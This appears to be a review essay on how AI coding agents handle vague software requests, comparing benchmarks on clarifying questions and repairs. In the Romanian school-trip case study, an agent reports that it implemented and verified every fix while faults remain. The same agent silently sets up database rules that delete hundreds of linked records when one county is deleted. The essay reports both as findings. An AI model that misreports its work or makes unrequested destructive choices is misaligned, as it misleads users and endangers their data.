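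The vague requests in *Asuka-Bench* are also less vague than hers. Wang and colleagues instructed the model that wrote them to cover every function in the specification and leave out only the details. The request for the supplier site is well over a hundred words long, while hers doesn't mention cancellations. The sites are front ends with made-up data, so an agent can add a second studio without moving anyone's bookings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about choices that are hard to reverse.

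### When a repair breaks something else

Pass rates in *Asuka-Bench* are cumulative, which may mean that a test still counts as passed if a later repair breaks the feature. In *FronTalk*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured such breakage directly. They wrote ten requests for each of 100 websites and gave them to models either all at once or one at a time. The requests were for new features or design changes and didn't report failures.

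The results varied a lot between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 57.2% of the tests when it got all ten requests together and 75.0% when it got them one by one, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 77.5% to 45.5% with the same change. By the last turn, 22.8% of what had worked when Claude first built it no longer worked, compared with 4.5% for Gemini.

Wu and colleagues were able to prevent nearly all of this by having a browser agent check the site against both earlier and new requests after each turn, and then having the model rewrite its code. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may drop fewer earlier requests. But someone who asks for a waiting list should still check afterwards that the cancellation deadline works, or have the agent check.

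### A school-trip app and 56 hours of testing

A case from Romania suggests what it takes for people to find the faults themselves. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest who can't program, wanted an app to manage school trips. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes the first version, which she made with Christian Mancas, a database specialist. They wrote a long prompt in Romanian for Google AI Studio, which builds apps from descriptions. The prompt covered the data to store, the minimum and maximum class size, who could join a trip and how to arrange the menus. The agent built the app in about seven minutes.

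Testing the app took more than 24 hours. It looked good and enforced many of the rules, but it accepted future birth dates if the user typed them instead of using the calendar. In one table, the headings were a column away from their data. Mancas and Mancas had left two rules out of the prompt, one as a test and the other because it seemed obvious, and the agent didn't infer either. A class could book the same trip twice on the same day, and the testers moved a trip to the year 1.

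Their second paper, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), describes the repairs. They first sent the agent 13 general rules, 27 faults and 10 requests for improvements. It replied that it had implemented and verified everything. The agent did sort the lists, realign the headings and block duplicate trips, but users could still type any birth date, resizing a column sometimes crashed the app, and Microsoft Access couldn't open the backup files that were supposed to be in its format.

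After a second list, the agent fixed the birth dates. It also wrote a script to create an Access database from exported data, but the script looked for a file name that didn't match the one the app used. After a third list, the agent fixed this and most of the remaining faults. Mancas and Mancas then spent more than 20 hours retesting the whole app, found no new faults, and shared it with colleagues.

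They gave up on some of what they wanted. They had asked for a Microsoft Access application and got a website that imitates one. The app's Access backups never worked, so they told the agent to remove the backup button and relied on other ways to export the data. They also accepted a menu with a misleading name because they had a deadline.

The agent's most dangerous choice wasn't visible on the screen. It had set up the database so that deleting a county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, which could mean hundreds of entries in seven other tables. Nobody had asked for this, and the agent hadn't mentioned it. An attempt to run an exported script in other database programs revealed the rule. The agent then removed it from the script, but the app may still delete data this way.

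Together they spent more than 56 hours on testing and corrections, while the agent worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes. Once they described a fault precisely, the agent usually fixed it in one or two attempts, so finding the faults was harder. They conclude that people who can't program can get a bug-free app this way. That seems too optimistic, since the database specialist did about a fifth of the work, including the checks on exported data that exposed the deletion rule.

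### Experiments with both questions and repairs

An agent can also ask questions first and then repair what it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' *InteractWeb-Bench* allows this, but all nine models averaged less than one question per site, and the best model met only 38.8% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty.

These agents checked their own work. They wrote a list of things to look for, clicked through the site and got back a screenshot and a description of the first problem. Models that checked more often didn't clearly do better. Wang and colleagues think the agents fixed the faults they saw without asking whether they had misunderstood the request.

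*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had to finish asking questions before writing any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. It used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. GPT-5.6 Luna passed every test on 49 tasks when it had to ask first and on 26 when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39 and 13.

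Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse their old assumptions with the client's new answers when they ask questions while coding. The agents that could ask throughout also did worse when the researchers quizzed them on the requirements, so they may simply have learned less from the client. In both versions, the simulated client answered questions but didn't try the software or report what was wrong with it.

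Peng and colleagues' *ICAE-Bench* also lets agents ask questions during a build. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a model questioned a simulated user before an agent built games, small apps and websites, but the experiment included no repairs after delivery. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an agent can interview a simulated customer, put its product online, test it and improve it. However, the products are other AI agents, and the building agent improves them using tests it generates itself.

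None of these experiments compares an agent that asks and then repairs with one that only repairs. Researchers could test this by adding two groups to *Asuka-Bench*, one that can ask questions before the first build and one that starts with the full specification, and giving both the same two repairs. They should also try a simulated user who reports only what an ordinary person would notice. If questions mainly help with faults that people don't notice, asking should help more with that user than with one who knows the result of every failed test.

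## Whether the answers lead to better software

Suppose the agent asks the yoga teacher how late a client may cancel, and she replies, "Twelve hours before class." The agent still has to implement that rule. It must compare the cancellation time with the start of the class, return the client's credit if the cancellation was early enough, and apply the same rule on the client's page and the teacher's. It must also preserve the rule when it rewrites the booking page an hour later to add a waiting list. A mistake at any of these steps makes the app wrong, even if the question was good.

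Three benchmarks measure how much answers improve the software, on tasks of very different sizes. Agents build whole programs in *ICAE-Bench* (Peng and colleagues, July 2026) and repair existing code in *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models work on short programming puzzles.

### Turning a specification into a vague request

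In *ICAE-Bench*, an AI agent writes each specification from a working open-source program and includes one or two worked examples per feature. The specifications average 6,764 tokens (words or parts of words). A language model then plays an operations manager with no technical background and rewrites the specification as a request about business problems. It is instructed to leave out technical details, mention one or two internal matters without explaining them, and avoid words that would reveal the hidden requirements. The requests average 276 tokens, about 4% as long as the specifications.

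For each requirement it has hidden, the model also writes a record with a prepared answer and at least three phrases that should trigger it. The average project has slightly more than 20 hidden requirements. The simulated user plays a strict technical lead who volunteers nothing. When the agent asks a question, the simulated user looks for matching records and can address up to three points in one reply. If nothing matches, it gives a stock response. The agent may ask 16 questions, so it could learn up to 48 facts, more than twice as many as the average project requires.

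The researchers test the result by turning the program's original tests into pairs of inputs and expected outputs. A model adds harder cases, such as extreme values and unusual combinations, and the researchers keep only those that the original program passes. The agent must supply a script that runs the tests, and the researchers run it on a fresh system, so a program that works only on the agent's own setup fails. All inputs and outputs are text, so the benchmark doesn't cover the screens that a yoga teacher would see.

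### What the agents built

Six models attempted all 480 projects in Claude Code. Their instructions included the warning "Anything left unclarified will turn into bugs", and they used between 11 and 15 of their 16 questions on average.

| Model | Hidden requirements recovered | All tests passed | Worked examples passed | Added harder tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 38.2% | 48.5% | 35.5% |
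| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 37.2% | 50.3% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 27.0% | 37.0% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 21.8% | 29.0% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

GPT-5.5 learned more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower. A one-point gap is too small to rank the two models, but the extra answers didn't give GPT-5.5 a lead. Opus may also have had a slight advantage because the researchers had used it to check the specifications for errors. In the most extreme case, MiniMax-M2.5 recovered 44% of the requirements but passed almost nothing, mainly because its programs often failed to run or came without the required script.

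Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 programs passed every test, or 2.7% at best. GPT-5.5's programs nearly always ran, but 443 gave the wrong output on at least one test, and 179 gave no output on at least one.

When the software produces a wrong output, the agent may never have learned the rule, or it may have learned the rule and then forgotten it or programmed it badly. To separate these possibilities, Peng and colleagues took the 50 smallest projects and gave the agent every prepared answer along with the vague request before it started, so it had no need to ask. If missing information were the only problem, agents should have done as well with this version as with the full specification. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and the two Claude models did worse with it, and got their best results from the full specification. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 did not follow this pattern.

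The full specification gives the rules for each feature alongside its examples. In the other version, the agent gets a business memo followed by separate answers, and has to work out where each one applies. For the booking app, the answers might include the cancellation deadline, the size of the room and whether there is a waiting list. None of those answers covers whether the first person on the list gets the place when someone cancels too late.

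The rewriting may also have lost a few details. GPT-5.5 compared the two versions and judged them equivalent for all 50 projects, with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1, but it could have missed a detail that some test depends on.

### When more answers didn't help

Peng and colleagues also tested one model, GLM-5.1, under different conditions on the same 50 small projects. The first row of the table is the baseline, and each of the other rows differs from it in one condition.

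| Condition | Hidden requirements recovered | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 questions, DeepSeek V3.2 as the simulated user | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 8 questions | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 24 questions | 71.4% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as the simulated user | 64.4% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the simulated user | 75.2% | 27.4% |
| OpenHands in place of Claude Code | 72.0% | 28.4% |
| The original program's libraries already installed | 69.1% | 28.4% |
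| Worked examples supplied as ready-to-run files | 61.2% | 61.8% |

Going from 8 questions to 16 raised the pass rate by 14.5 percentage points. Another eight questions uncovered more requirements, but the pass rate fell by 3 points. With 50 projects, a drop that small could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the last eight questions didn't help much. Peng and colleagues note that a larger share of the questions got the stock response (31.9%, up from 27.7%), and they suggest that the additional answers gave the agent more information to combine.

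Four of the changes raised the share of recovered requirements by at least 5 points, and all four lowered the pass rate. Some of these changes also affected how the agents wrote software, so the results don't show that knowing more requirements made the software worse. OpenHands changes how the agent edits files and runs commands. GPT-5.5 also recovered more requirements with OpenHands, 76.8% compared with 73.2%, but its pass rate fell from 53.3% to 31.5%. With the libraries installed, GLM-5.1's programs went from about half as long as the originals to almost seven times as long, which gave it many more chances to make mistakes.

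The measure of recovered requirements is also fairly loose. The model that plays the user writes both the reply and the log of which records it matched. A weaker model might log a match and then give a muddled answer, which could explain why Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the highest share of recovered requirements in the table but one of the lowest pass rates.

The smallest budget in these experiments is eight questions. Peng and colleagues never made an agent build from the vague request without asking any, so *ICAE-Bench* can't show how asking no questions would affect the results. GLM-5.1 might have scored far below 22.9% if it had guessed everything, but it might also have scored about the same, because its pass rate only loosely followed the number of answers.

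### Examples the agent can run

In the condition with the largest gain in the table, the agent recovered slightly fewer requirements. The worked examples were already in its folder, as files with the inputs, the expected outputs and the right format, so it could run its program on them, see which ones failed and fix the code. In every other condition, it had to ask for the examples, which came in pieces, and build its own tests from them.

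Peng and colleagues attribute the 24-point gain to this immediate feedback, since the agent could get the same examples by asking in either condition. They are probably right about the main cause, but the agent may not have asked for all the examples, so having the files may also have given it more information. The simulated user's records list the examples separately from the hidden requirements, and the examples don't appear to be included in the share of requirements recovered. The files also show the exact output format, and a program that calculates the right answer fails the test if it prints the answer in the wrong format.

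The agent also did better on tests it hadn't seen, so it didn't simply copy the expected outputs into its program. If examples matter this much, they might account for part of the jump between 8 and 16 questions. An agent with only eight questions may have used them all to ask about rules rather than examples.

For the booking app, the agent could ask the teacher about a specific case as well as the rule. If a class starts at 6 p.m., and one client cancels at 5:30 a.m. that day and another at 7 a.m., who gets a credit back? The teacher can easily answer that only the first does, and the agent can turn her answer into two tests to run after every later change. The detailed failure reports in *Asuka-Bench* served a similar purpose after the first build. Peng and colleagues took their examples from finished software, but a real owner would have to come up with her own.

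### Repairs to existing code

The gains from asking look much larger in *Ambig-SWE*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared three conditions using 500 reports of bugs and missing features from 12 Python projects. Each report came with tests that check whether a fix works.

In the "Full" condition, the agent gets the original report and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions. In the "Hidden" condition, it gets only a summary and can't ask questions. GPT-4o wrote the summaries under instructions to keep the general problem and drop anything that would let an agent solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. In the "Interaction" condition, the agent gets the summary and must question a simulated user in at most three exchanges. The simulated user has the full report, the discussion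 and a list of the files that need changing.

All six models solved significantly more problems with questions than without, a relative gain of up to 74%. All six still did significantly worse than with the full report. Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8% of the problems when it asked questions. If the 74% gain was Haiku's, its rate without questions was about 15%, and the answers added about 11 percentage points. If the gain was Claude Sonnet 3.5's, the rate rose from about 23% to 39.6%, or 17 points. GLM-5.1's improvement between 8 and 16 questions in *ICAE-Bench* is also a relative gain, of 63%.

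The next table gives absolute rates for five of the models. The figures marked "about" are calculations from other results in the paper.

| Model | Solved with a summary and questions | Solved with the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 62% | about 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | about 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | about 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | about 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | about 9% |

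One passage in the paper gives 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 with questions, which doesn't match the more detailed results. Whichever figure is right, a large relative gain can mean little for the weaker models, since Llama could double its success rate and still fail on nine problems out of ten.

Asking questions didn't save the agents any work. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps with questions and 65 without. The paper's sixth model, Qwen 3 Coder, took about 65 either way. In some runs, the simulated user told Qwen which file to change, but Qwen still searched the code and found the same file.

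A newer model came closer to matching its results with full reports. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar set of vague repair tasks. It solved 54.8% without questions and 61.2% when it could ask. With a second agent that only watched for missing information, it solved 69.4%, close to the 70.4% it solved with the full reports. That is a relative gain of 27% over working without questions. A stronger model can work out more by itself, which leaves less room for an improvement as large as 74%.

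### One to three missing facts

*ClarifyCodeBench* takes its 419 puzzles from a standard collection of programming-contest problems. Two doctoral students deleted one to three facts from each puzzle, 1.6 on average, and wrote the question that would recover each fact. A model can ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, and then has to write a program that passes all the hidden tests.

GPT-5, the best of the six models, solved 52.5% of the puzzles when given the complete text and 41.1% when given the vague text and allowed to ask questions. Across the six models, this drop ranged from 7.8 percentage points (GPT-4o, from 35.0% to 27.2%) to 19.8 (Qwen3-235B, from 47.5% to 27.7%). The models did even worse with the vague text when they couldn't ask questions.

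Most of the models asked fewer questions than the puzzles required, so much of this loss comes from answers they never got. The benchmark also penalises some reasonable questions. If a model asks about something that isn't on the students' list, it gets the reply that nothing is unclear on that point, which could make it less likely to ask again.

Fang and colleagues then gave the models all the right questions and answers as a ready-made conversation. The models did better, but still slightly worse than with the complete text. Peng and colleagues found the same thing when they gave models all the prepared answers at once. The shortfall is small here, perhaps because a model can easily fit two or three answers into a one-page puzzle.

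Some of the failures have little to do with missing facts. One puzzle asks for "one shortest palindrome" that begins with a given string (a palindrome reads the same in both directions). The full text includes an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA. After the students deleted the example, the puzzle still asked for the shortest palindrome, but a model wrote a program that adds the whole string in reverse. This gives ABCCBA, which is one letter too long.

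Another puzzle describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty when the program needs to remove a card. That sentence follows from the numbers that remained. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed, even though the text still said that the stack starts with 100 cards.

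Both cases look more like failures to apply a stated requirement than failures to notice an ambiguity, which is how Fang and colleagues present them. The example deleted from the palindrome puzzle added no new rule, but a model that had it could have used it to check its program, much as GLM-5.1 used its ready-to-run files.

### Why answers helped more in some tasks

Part of the difference comes from what each study compares. The 74% in *Ambig-SWE* compares results with questions to results without them, a comparison *ICAE-Bench* never makes. The scoring also differs. A repair or a puzzle counts as solved only if the program passes every test, while Peng and colleagues give credit for each test separately. If they had counted only programs that passed every test, the best model would have scored under 3%.

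The size of the task also matters. *ICAE-Bench* allows a fairly direct comparison between its full set of projects, whose original programs average about 35,500 lines of code, and its 50 smallest, which average about 980. GPT-5.5 recovered almost the same share of the hidden requirements in both (73.7% and 73.2%), but it passed 37.2% of the tests in the full set and 53.3% in the small projects. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% and 48.2%, although it recovered slightly fewer requirements in the small projects. The agents had about as much information in both cases, but in the full set they had to apply it across much more code. In a repair task, by contrast, the rest of the program already works, and the agent may need to change only a few lines.

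A test is less likely to pass the more hidden requirements it depends on. Suppose an agent learns each hidden requirement with a probability of 70% and correctly programs 90% of those it learns. A test that depends on one hidden requirement then passes with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, and a test that depends on three passes with a probability of 0.63³, or 25%. The 90% is invented, and real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an agent can learn most of what it needs and still fail most of the tests. A puzzle in *ClarifyCodeBench* can depend on at most three hidden facts, while a project in *ICAE-Bench* has about 20 that can combine.

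Answers also differ in how directly they point to the code. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user could name the file to change, and most models solved a larger share of the problems where they learned this. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of those problems and 37.9% of the others, while DeepSeek-V2 solved 13.2% and 4.6%. The difference was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4 (67.2% and 60.8%), which was better at finding the file on its own, and Qwen did slightly worse when it was told the file. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of problems may have differed in other ways, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned which file to change in only about 45 cases.

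The yoga teacher can't give an answer like that. When she says "twelve hours", no file contains a cancellation rule yet, so the agent has to decide where the rule belongs and what else it affects. In that respect her app is more like the projects in *ICAE-Bench* than a repair, though a booking app for one studio is probably closer in size to the 50 small projects than to the full set.

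## Whether agents ask the right questions

The yoga teacher can tell the agent about her twelve-hour rule only if it asks about cancellations. It might instead ask which database she prefers, or ask nothing. Several benchmarks from 2026 are designed to measure how often agents fail to ask important questions and how often they ask unnecessary ones. Most score only the conversation and end before any software is built.

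### Eighty decisions and ten questions

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Red Hat and IBM released *SpecBench*, which tests how well an agent can learn someone's preferences for a software project from a few questions. It has 50 projects, including a portfolio website, a meal planner and a clinic's appointment system, each with a checklist of 80 multiple-choice design questions. Language models play 48 people, who vary in technical experience, priorities and willingness to talk.

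One of the 48 is Maya Chen, a 34-year-old yoga teacher who runs a small studio in Portland, Oregon, and manages about 60 regular clients with a Google Sheet and a WhatsApp group. She is tired of double bookings, can't spend more than $20 a month, and pictures Excel when someone says "database".

Each simulated person answers all 80 questions for every project, and these answers become the key. People can say they have no preference, in which case the question doesn't count. This is one of the questions for the tool that checks machine-learning models for bias, in shortened form:

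*How should the tool handle privacy laws that restrict the use of sensitive demographic data?*

1. Calculate the results without storing the sensitive data.
2. Replace the sensitive details with codes that still allow comparisons between groups.
3. Rely on legal exemptions for bias monitoring and process the data normally.
4. Offer separate modes for different jurisdictions.

A real yoga teacher would probably have no opinion about this, so some of the answer key may reflect a model's idea of what a yoga teacher would choose.

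In the first task, the agent gets a description of the project, the 80 questions and a summary of the person's earlier conversation about a different project. It may ask no questions, up to 5 or up to 10, all multiple-choice and one at a time, before it predicts all 80 answers. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Cursor CLI with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro and their own agent, Buddy, with Opus 4.6. They instructed the agents to stop early only if they were confident about the whole checklist.

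| Agent | Cases that improved from 0 to 5 questions | From 5 to 10 | From 0 to 10 | Average questions asked out of 10 | Runs that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy | 74% | 77% | 92% | 10.0 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 62% | 67% | 80% | 10.0 | 1% |
| Cursor CLI | 62% | 61% | 78% | 9.9 | 3% |
| Gemini CLI | 50% | 57% | 61% | 9.2 | 17% |

These percentages count how often the predictions improved, not by how much. An agent could ask ten questions from the checklist and learn up to ten of the 80 answers, so its score should nearly always rise a little. By that standard, Gemini CLI's 61% is poor. In the other 39% of cases, it must have asked about things it could already guess, or changed correct guesses to wrong ones after hearing the answers.

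Wang and colleagues compare Gemini CLI to "an overconfident solo developer" because it stopped asking early more often than the other agents. But it used 9.2 of its 10 allowed questions on average, so its main problem was probably poor questions or misuse of the answers. It also ran on the oldest model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the Gemini CLI software itself.

Claude Code and Cursor CLI used nearly all the questions they were allowed, which made sense when they had 80 decisions to predict. They did the same in the second task, where the agent has no checklist and has to write a specification with nine sections. Three models, each playing the person who wants the software, grade the specification from 1 to 5 on coverage, precision, consistency, insight and readability. Extra questions brought little improvement, and some specifications got worse.

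### How Buddy chooses its questions

Buddy tries to work out most of the answers itself so that it can ask the user about the rest. It works like this:

1. It drafts a specification and lists the assumptions it made and the questions it couldn't settle.
2. It turns these into 8 to 12 design decisions, each with four options that a non-technical person could understand. For a personal website, one decision might be who can see it, with options from "fully public" to "invite-only".
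3. It reads the user's earlier conversations and writes a profile of facts, preferences and firm constraints. In one profile, a complaint that the booking service Mindbody was too expensive became a firm constraint on spending.
4. Three simulated copies of the user choose an option for each decision. All three have a summary of the earlier conversations. One also has the full profile, one has the profile with a fifth of its entries removed at random, and one has no profile.
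5. If all three confidently choose the same option, Buddy accepts it.
6. Buddy asks the user about the remaining decisions, starting with the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.
7. It writes the final specification, checks it for contradictions and removes features that nobody requested.

For the booking app, the three copies might agree that the teacher wants a plain timetable but disagree about whether clients should see who else is coming. Buddy would then ask her only whether to show clients each other's names.

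Agreement among the three copies is weaker evidence than it looks. They all run on the same model and read the same summary, so they can share a wrong assumption, as eight sketches by one model can. Buddy also considers a decision only if the request states or clearly implies the feature. If the teacher's request mentions only booking, Buddy may never ask whether she wants to take payment. And if she has never used the tool, Buddy has no earlier conversations to read.

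In the first task, ten questions improved Buddy's predictions in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for Claude Code, which ran on the same model. On a five-point scale, Buddy's specifications averaged 4.28, Claude Code's 4.24, Cursor CLI's 4.19 and Gemini CLI's 3.52. The 0.04 difference between Buddy and Claude Code is too small to establish that Buddy writes better specifications, although it needed fewer questions.

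Wang and colleagues built both Buddy and the benchmark. The three models that graded the specifications also played the users and ran the agents, so the grades could favour specifications written in a style those models tend to rate highly. The researchers built no software from the specifications, so they didn't test whether Buddy leads to better apps. Buddy is instructed to omit genuinely uncertain decisions from the specification, so the agent that builds the app would have to guess.

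### Counting missed and needless questions

Other benchmarks score individual questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 short programming problems and made each one ambiguous in three ways, by deleting the goal, deleting a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adapted 300 harder tasks, half of which involve changing existing software and half writing database queries. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had models interview a simulated client about 101 websites.

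| Benchmark | Effect of a missed question | Effect of a needless question |
|---|---|---|
| *ClarEval* | Lowers the share of missing conditions the agent recovers | Counts only if it pushes a useful question to a later turn |
| *HiL-Bench* | Lowers recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about | Lowers precision, the share of its questions that address a gap |
| *ReqElicitGym* | Lowers the share of hidden requirements the model finds | Lowers a timing score if it comes before a useful question |

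On *ClarEval*, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions in an average of 1.5 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns. Every task was ambiguous and the prompt encouraged the agents to ask, so these scores don't show whether an agent would also ask when a request was already clear. Turn counts also miss some of the user's effort, because a message with ten questions counts as one turn, and Li and colleagues found that GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

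*HiL-Bench*, from April 2026, is stricter about needless questions. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two instructions that conflict. The simulated user gives useful information only when a question targets one of these gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The main score combines precision and recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

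Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 90.7% of them when it had all the information, and on 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions addressed a gap. On the software tasks, none of the four models succeeded more than 9.4% of the time or found more than about 36% of the gaps.

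These drops are so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never completed without asking, and an agent needs every missing answer to succeed. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four missing answers, it finds all four only 14% of the time. With three independent attempts, it would find all four at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's actual success rate. Missing one answer matters less in a booking app, where the timetable still works even if the cancellation deadline is wrong.

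Trinh and colleagues also tested whether Claude could think of its questions at the start. When it had only the task description and couldn't look at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. This is evidence against having an agent ask everything before it does anything else. An agent building a new app has no old code to inspect, but it may have the teacher's website or spreadsheet. Some questions may also occur to it only when it starts designing the tables.

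*ReqElicitGym*, from February 2026, comes closest to the yoga teacher's situation. Its opening requests average about 22 words, and each leaves out about six requirements. The model can ask one question per turn for up to 20 turns. DeepSeek V3.2, the best of seven models, found 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20 turns and found only 13%. When the researchers let it reason before each question, it stopped after about eight turns and still found 11%, so the extra dozen questions took up the client's time and revealed little more.

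The models almost never asked about visual style. None found more than about 1% of the style requirements, while DeepSeek found nearly half of the requirements about content and how people use the site. Jin and colleagues call this a structural weakness, but for an app builder, missing a question about colour usually does less harm than missing one about privacy.

The benchmark's timing score compares the model's questions with an ideal conversation of the same length, so a model that asks one good question and then stops gets a perfect score. The score therefore has to be read together with the share of requirements found. To check the simulated client, Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with real users about a hair salon and a group of ski resorts. The simulated client failed to reveal something in 13% of the cases where the real user had revealed it, and revealed something in 8%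 of the cases where the real user hadn't.

The second agent in Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (March 2026) helped fix more bugs, but the success rates don't measure how many necessary questions it missed or how many needless ones it asked. *CONTRA* (October 2026) tested Edwards and Schuster's method on the *ClarifyCodeBench* puzzles and reports that it often missed necessary questions. *CONTRA*'s own method collects many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method had the best F1 score with all four models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though its developers ran the comparison themselves. Both results can be true, because a method can help with bug reports and still miss gaps in puzzles.

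### Training a model to ask

In *Asking What Matters*, from April 2026, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained their small model to choose relevant questions that users can answer. They scored the questions directly. Rewarding questions that lead to a working program would have taken far too much computing power, because a coding agent would have had to attempt a complete repair for every set of questions during training.

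They first showed the model, which has 8 billion parameters, 3,000 examples of incomplete bug reports with suitable questions. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, on another 1,000 reports. A second model gave each set of questions four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report.
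- **Diversity:** the share that aren't generic or repetitive.
- **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the full version of the report.
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the information requested.

The reward is the average of the four scores. The model checks them in this order, and a set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward. Otherwise, the model could earn points by asking users to repeat what they just said, since those questions are easy to answer.

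The researchers decided what counts as important by having a coding agent attempt 700 incomplete reports and estimating how much each kind of information affected its success. Information about the error, such as the message that appears when a program crashes, got the highest weight (0.340), while a description of what the program should do instead got 0.105. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking is approximate.

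The trained model was tested on 250 other incomplete reports. The same agent repaired the code in every condition, and only the source of the questions changed.

| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| No questions, but the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

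The trained model asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and had a slightly higher success rate, though the difference was only three bugs out of 250. For one bug report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the full report couldn't answer, while the trained model asked none.

Even after training, only about 37% of the model's questions were answerable, or about one useful answer per bug. GPT-5's percentage was roughly the same. A real user might know more than the full report contains, but might also struggle to find an error message that the simulated user can look up.

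Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version without the answerability score, and with its questions the share of bugs fixed rose to only 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent, but something else about the questions probably contributed to the weaker result. This version's share of answerable questions was 34%, not much lower than the full version's 37%. GPT-5 Nano's share was also 34%, and the agent fixed 29.6% of the bugs with its questions.

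Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train a 32-billion-parameter model on *HiL-Bench* tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. If we add these together for a task with four gaps, a question raises the expected reward when it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. At 15%, the expected gain, 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.25), roughly equals the expected loss, 0.85 × 0.1.

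That is quite a low bar, and a busy user might prefer a higher one. Still, precision and recall improved, and the model completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa. The researchers tested each kind of task on only 30 examples.

A trainer could use either method for an app-building agent, but the weights would have to change because there is no error message to ask about before the yoga teacher has an app. Someone would have to measure which missing decisions do the most damage in new apps, including harms that ordinary tests don't detect, such as showing clients each other's names.

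### Why agents ask too little

Wang and colleagues conjecture that coding agents tend to write code rather than ask questions because companies optimise them to finish tasks efficiently. Trinh and colleagues also blame benchmarks. Most coding benchmarks supply a complete specification and score only the finished program. If a detail is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly gets the same score as one that asks.

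In December 2025, AfterQuery's *App-Bench* gave ten app-building tools six projects, such as a financial dashboard and a hospital management system. Each prompt listed 20 to 40 required features, told the tool to make all the technical decisions itself and stated, "You are not allowed to ask the user any follow up questions." The tools could ask only for passwords to outside services. Two developers tested the finished apps by hand. The app builder Orchids did best, with 76.8% of the features, while Claude Code scored 67.5%, Replit 35.1% and Lovable 25.8%.

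This is a reasonable way to test whether a tool can build what someone has described, and the long feature lists leave less to clarify than the yoga teacher's sentence does. But a tool gets no credit for recognising that a detail is unclear. AfterQuery also gave each tool three attempts at each project and counted only the best one. A tool with a 40% chance of guessing an unclear detail correctly would have a 78% chance of being right at least once in three independent guesses. The yoga teacher might get only the first guess, and she would have to notice if it was wrong.

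A one-shot benchmark can make guessing look better than it would be for a real user, but this doesn't prove that such benchmarks cause agents to ask too few questions. *App-Bench* tested finished products, so its scores can't show what the products' makers rewarded during training.

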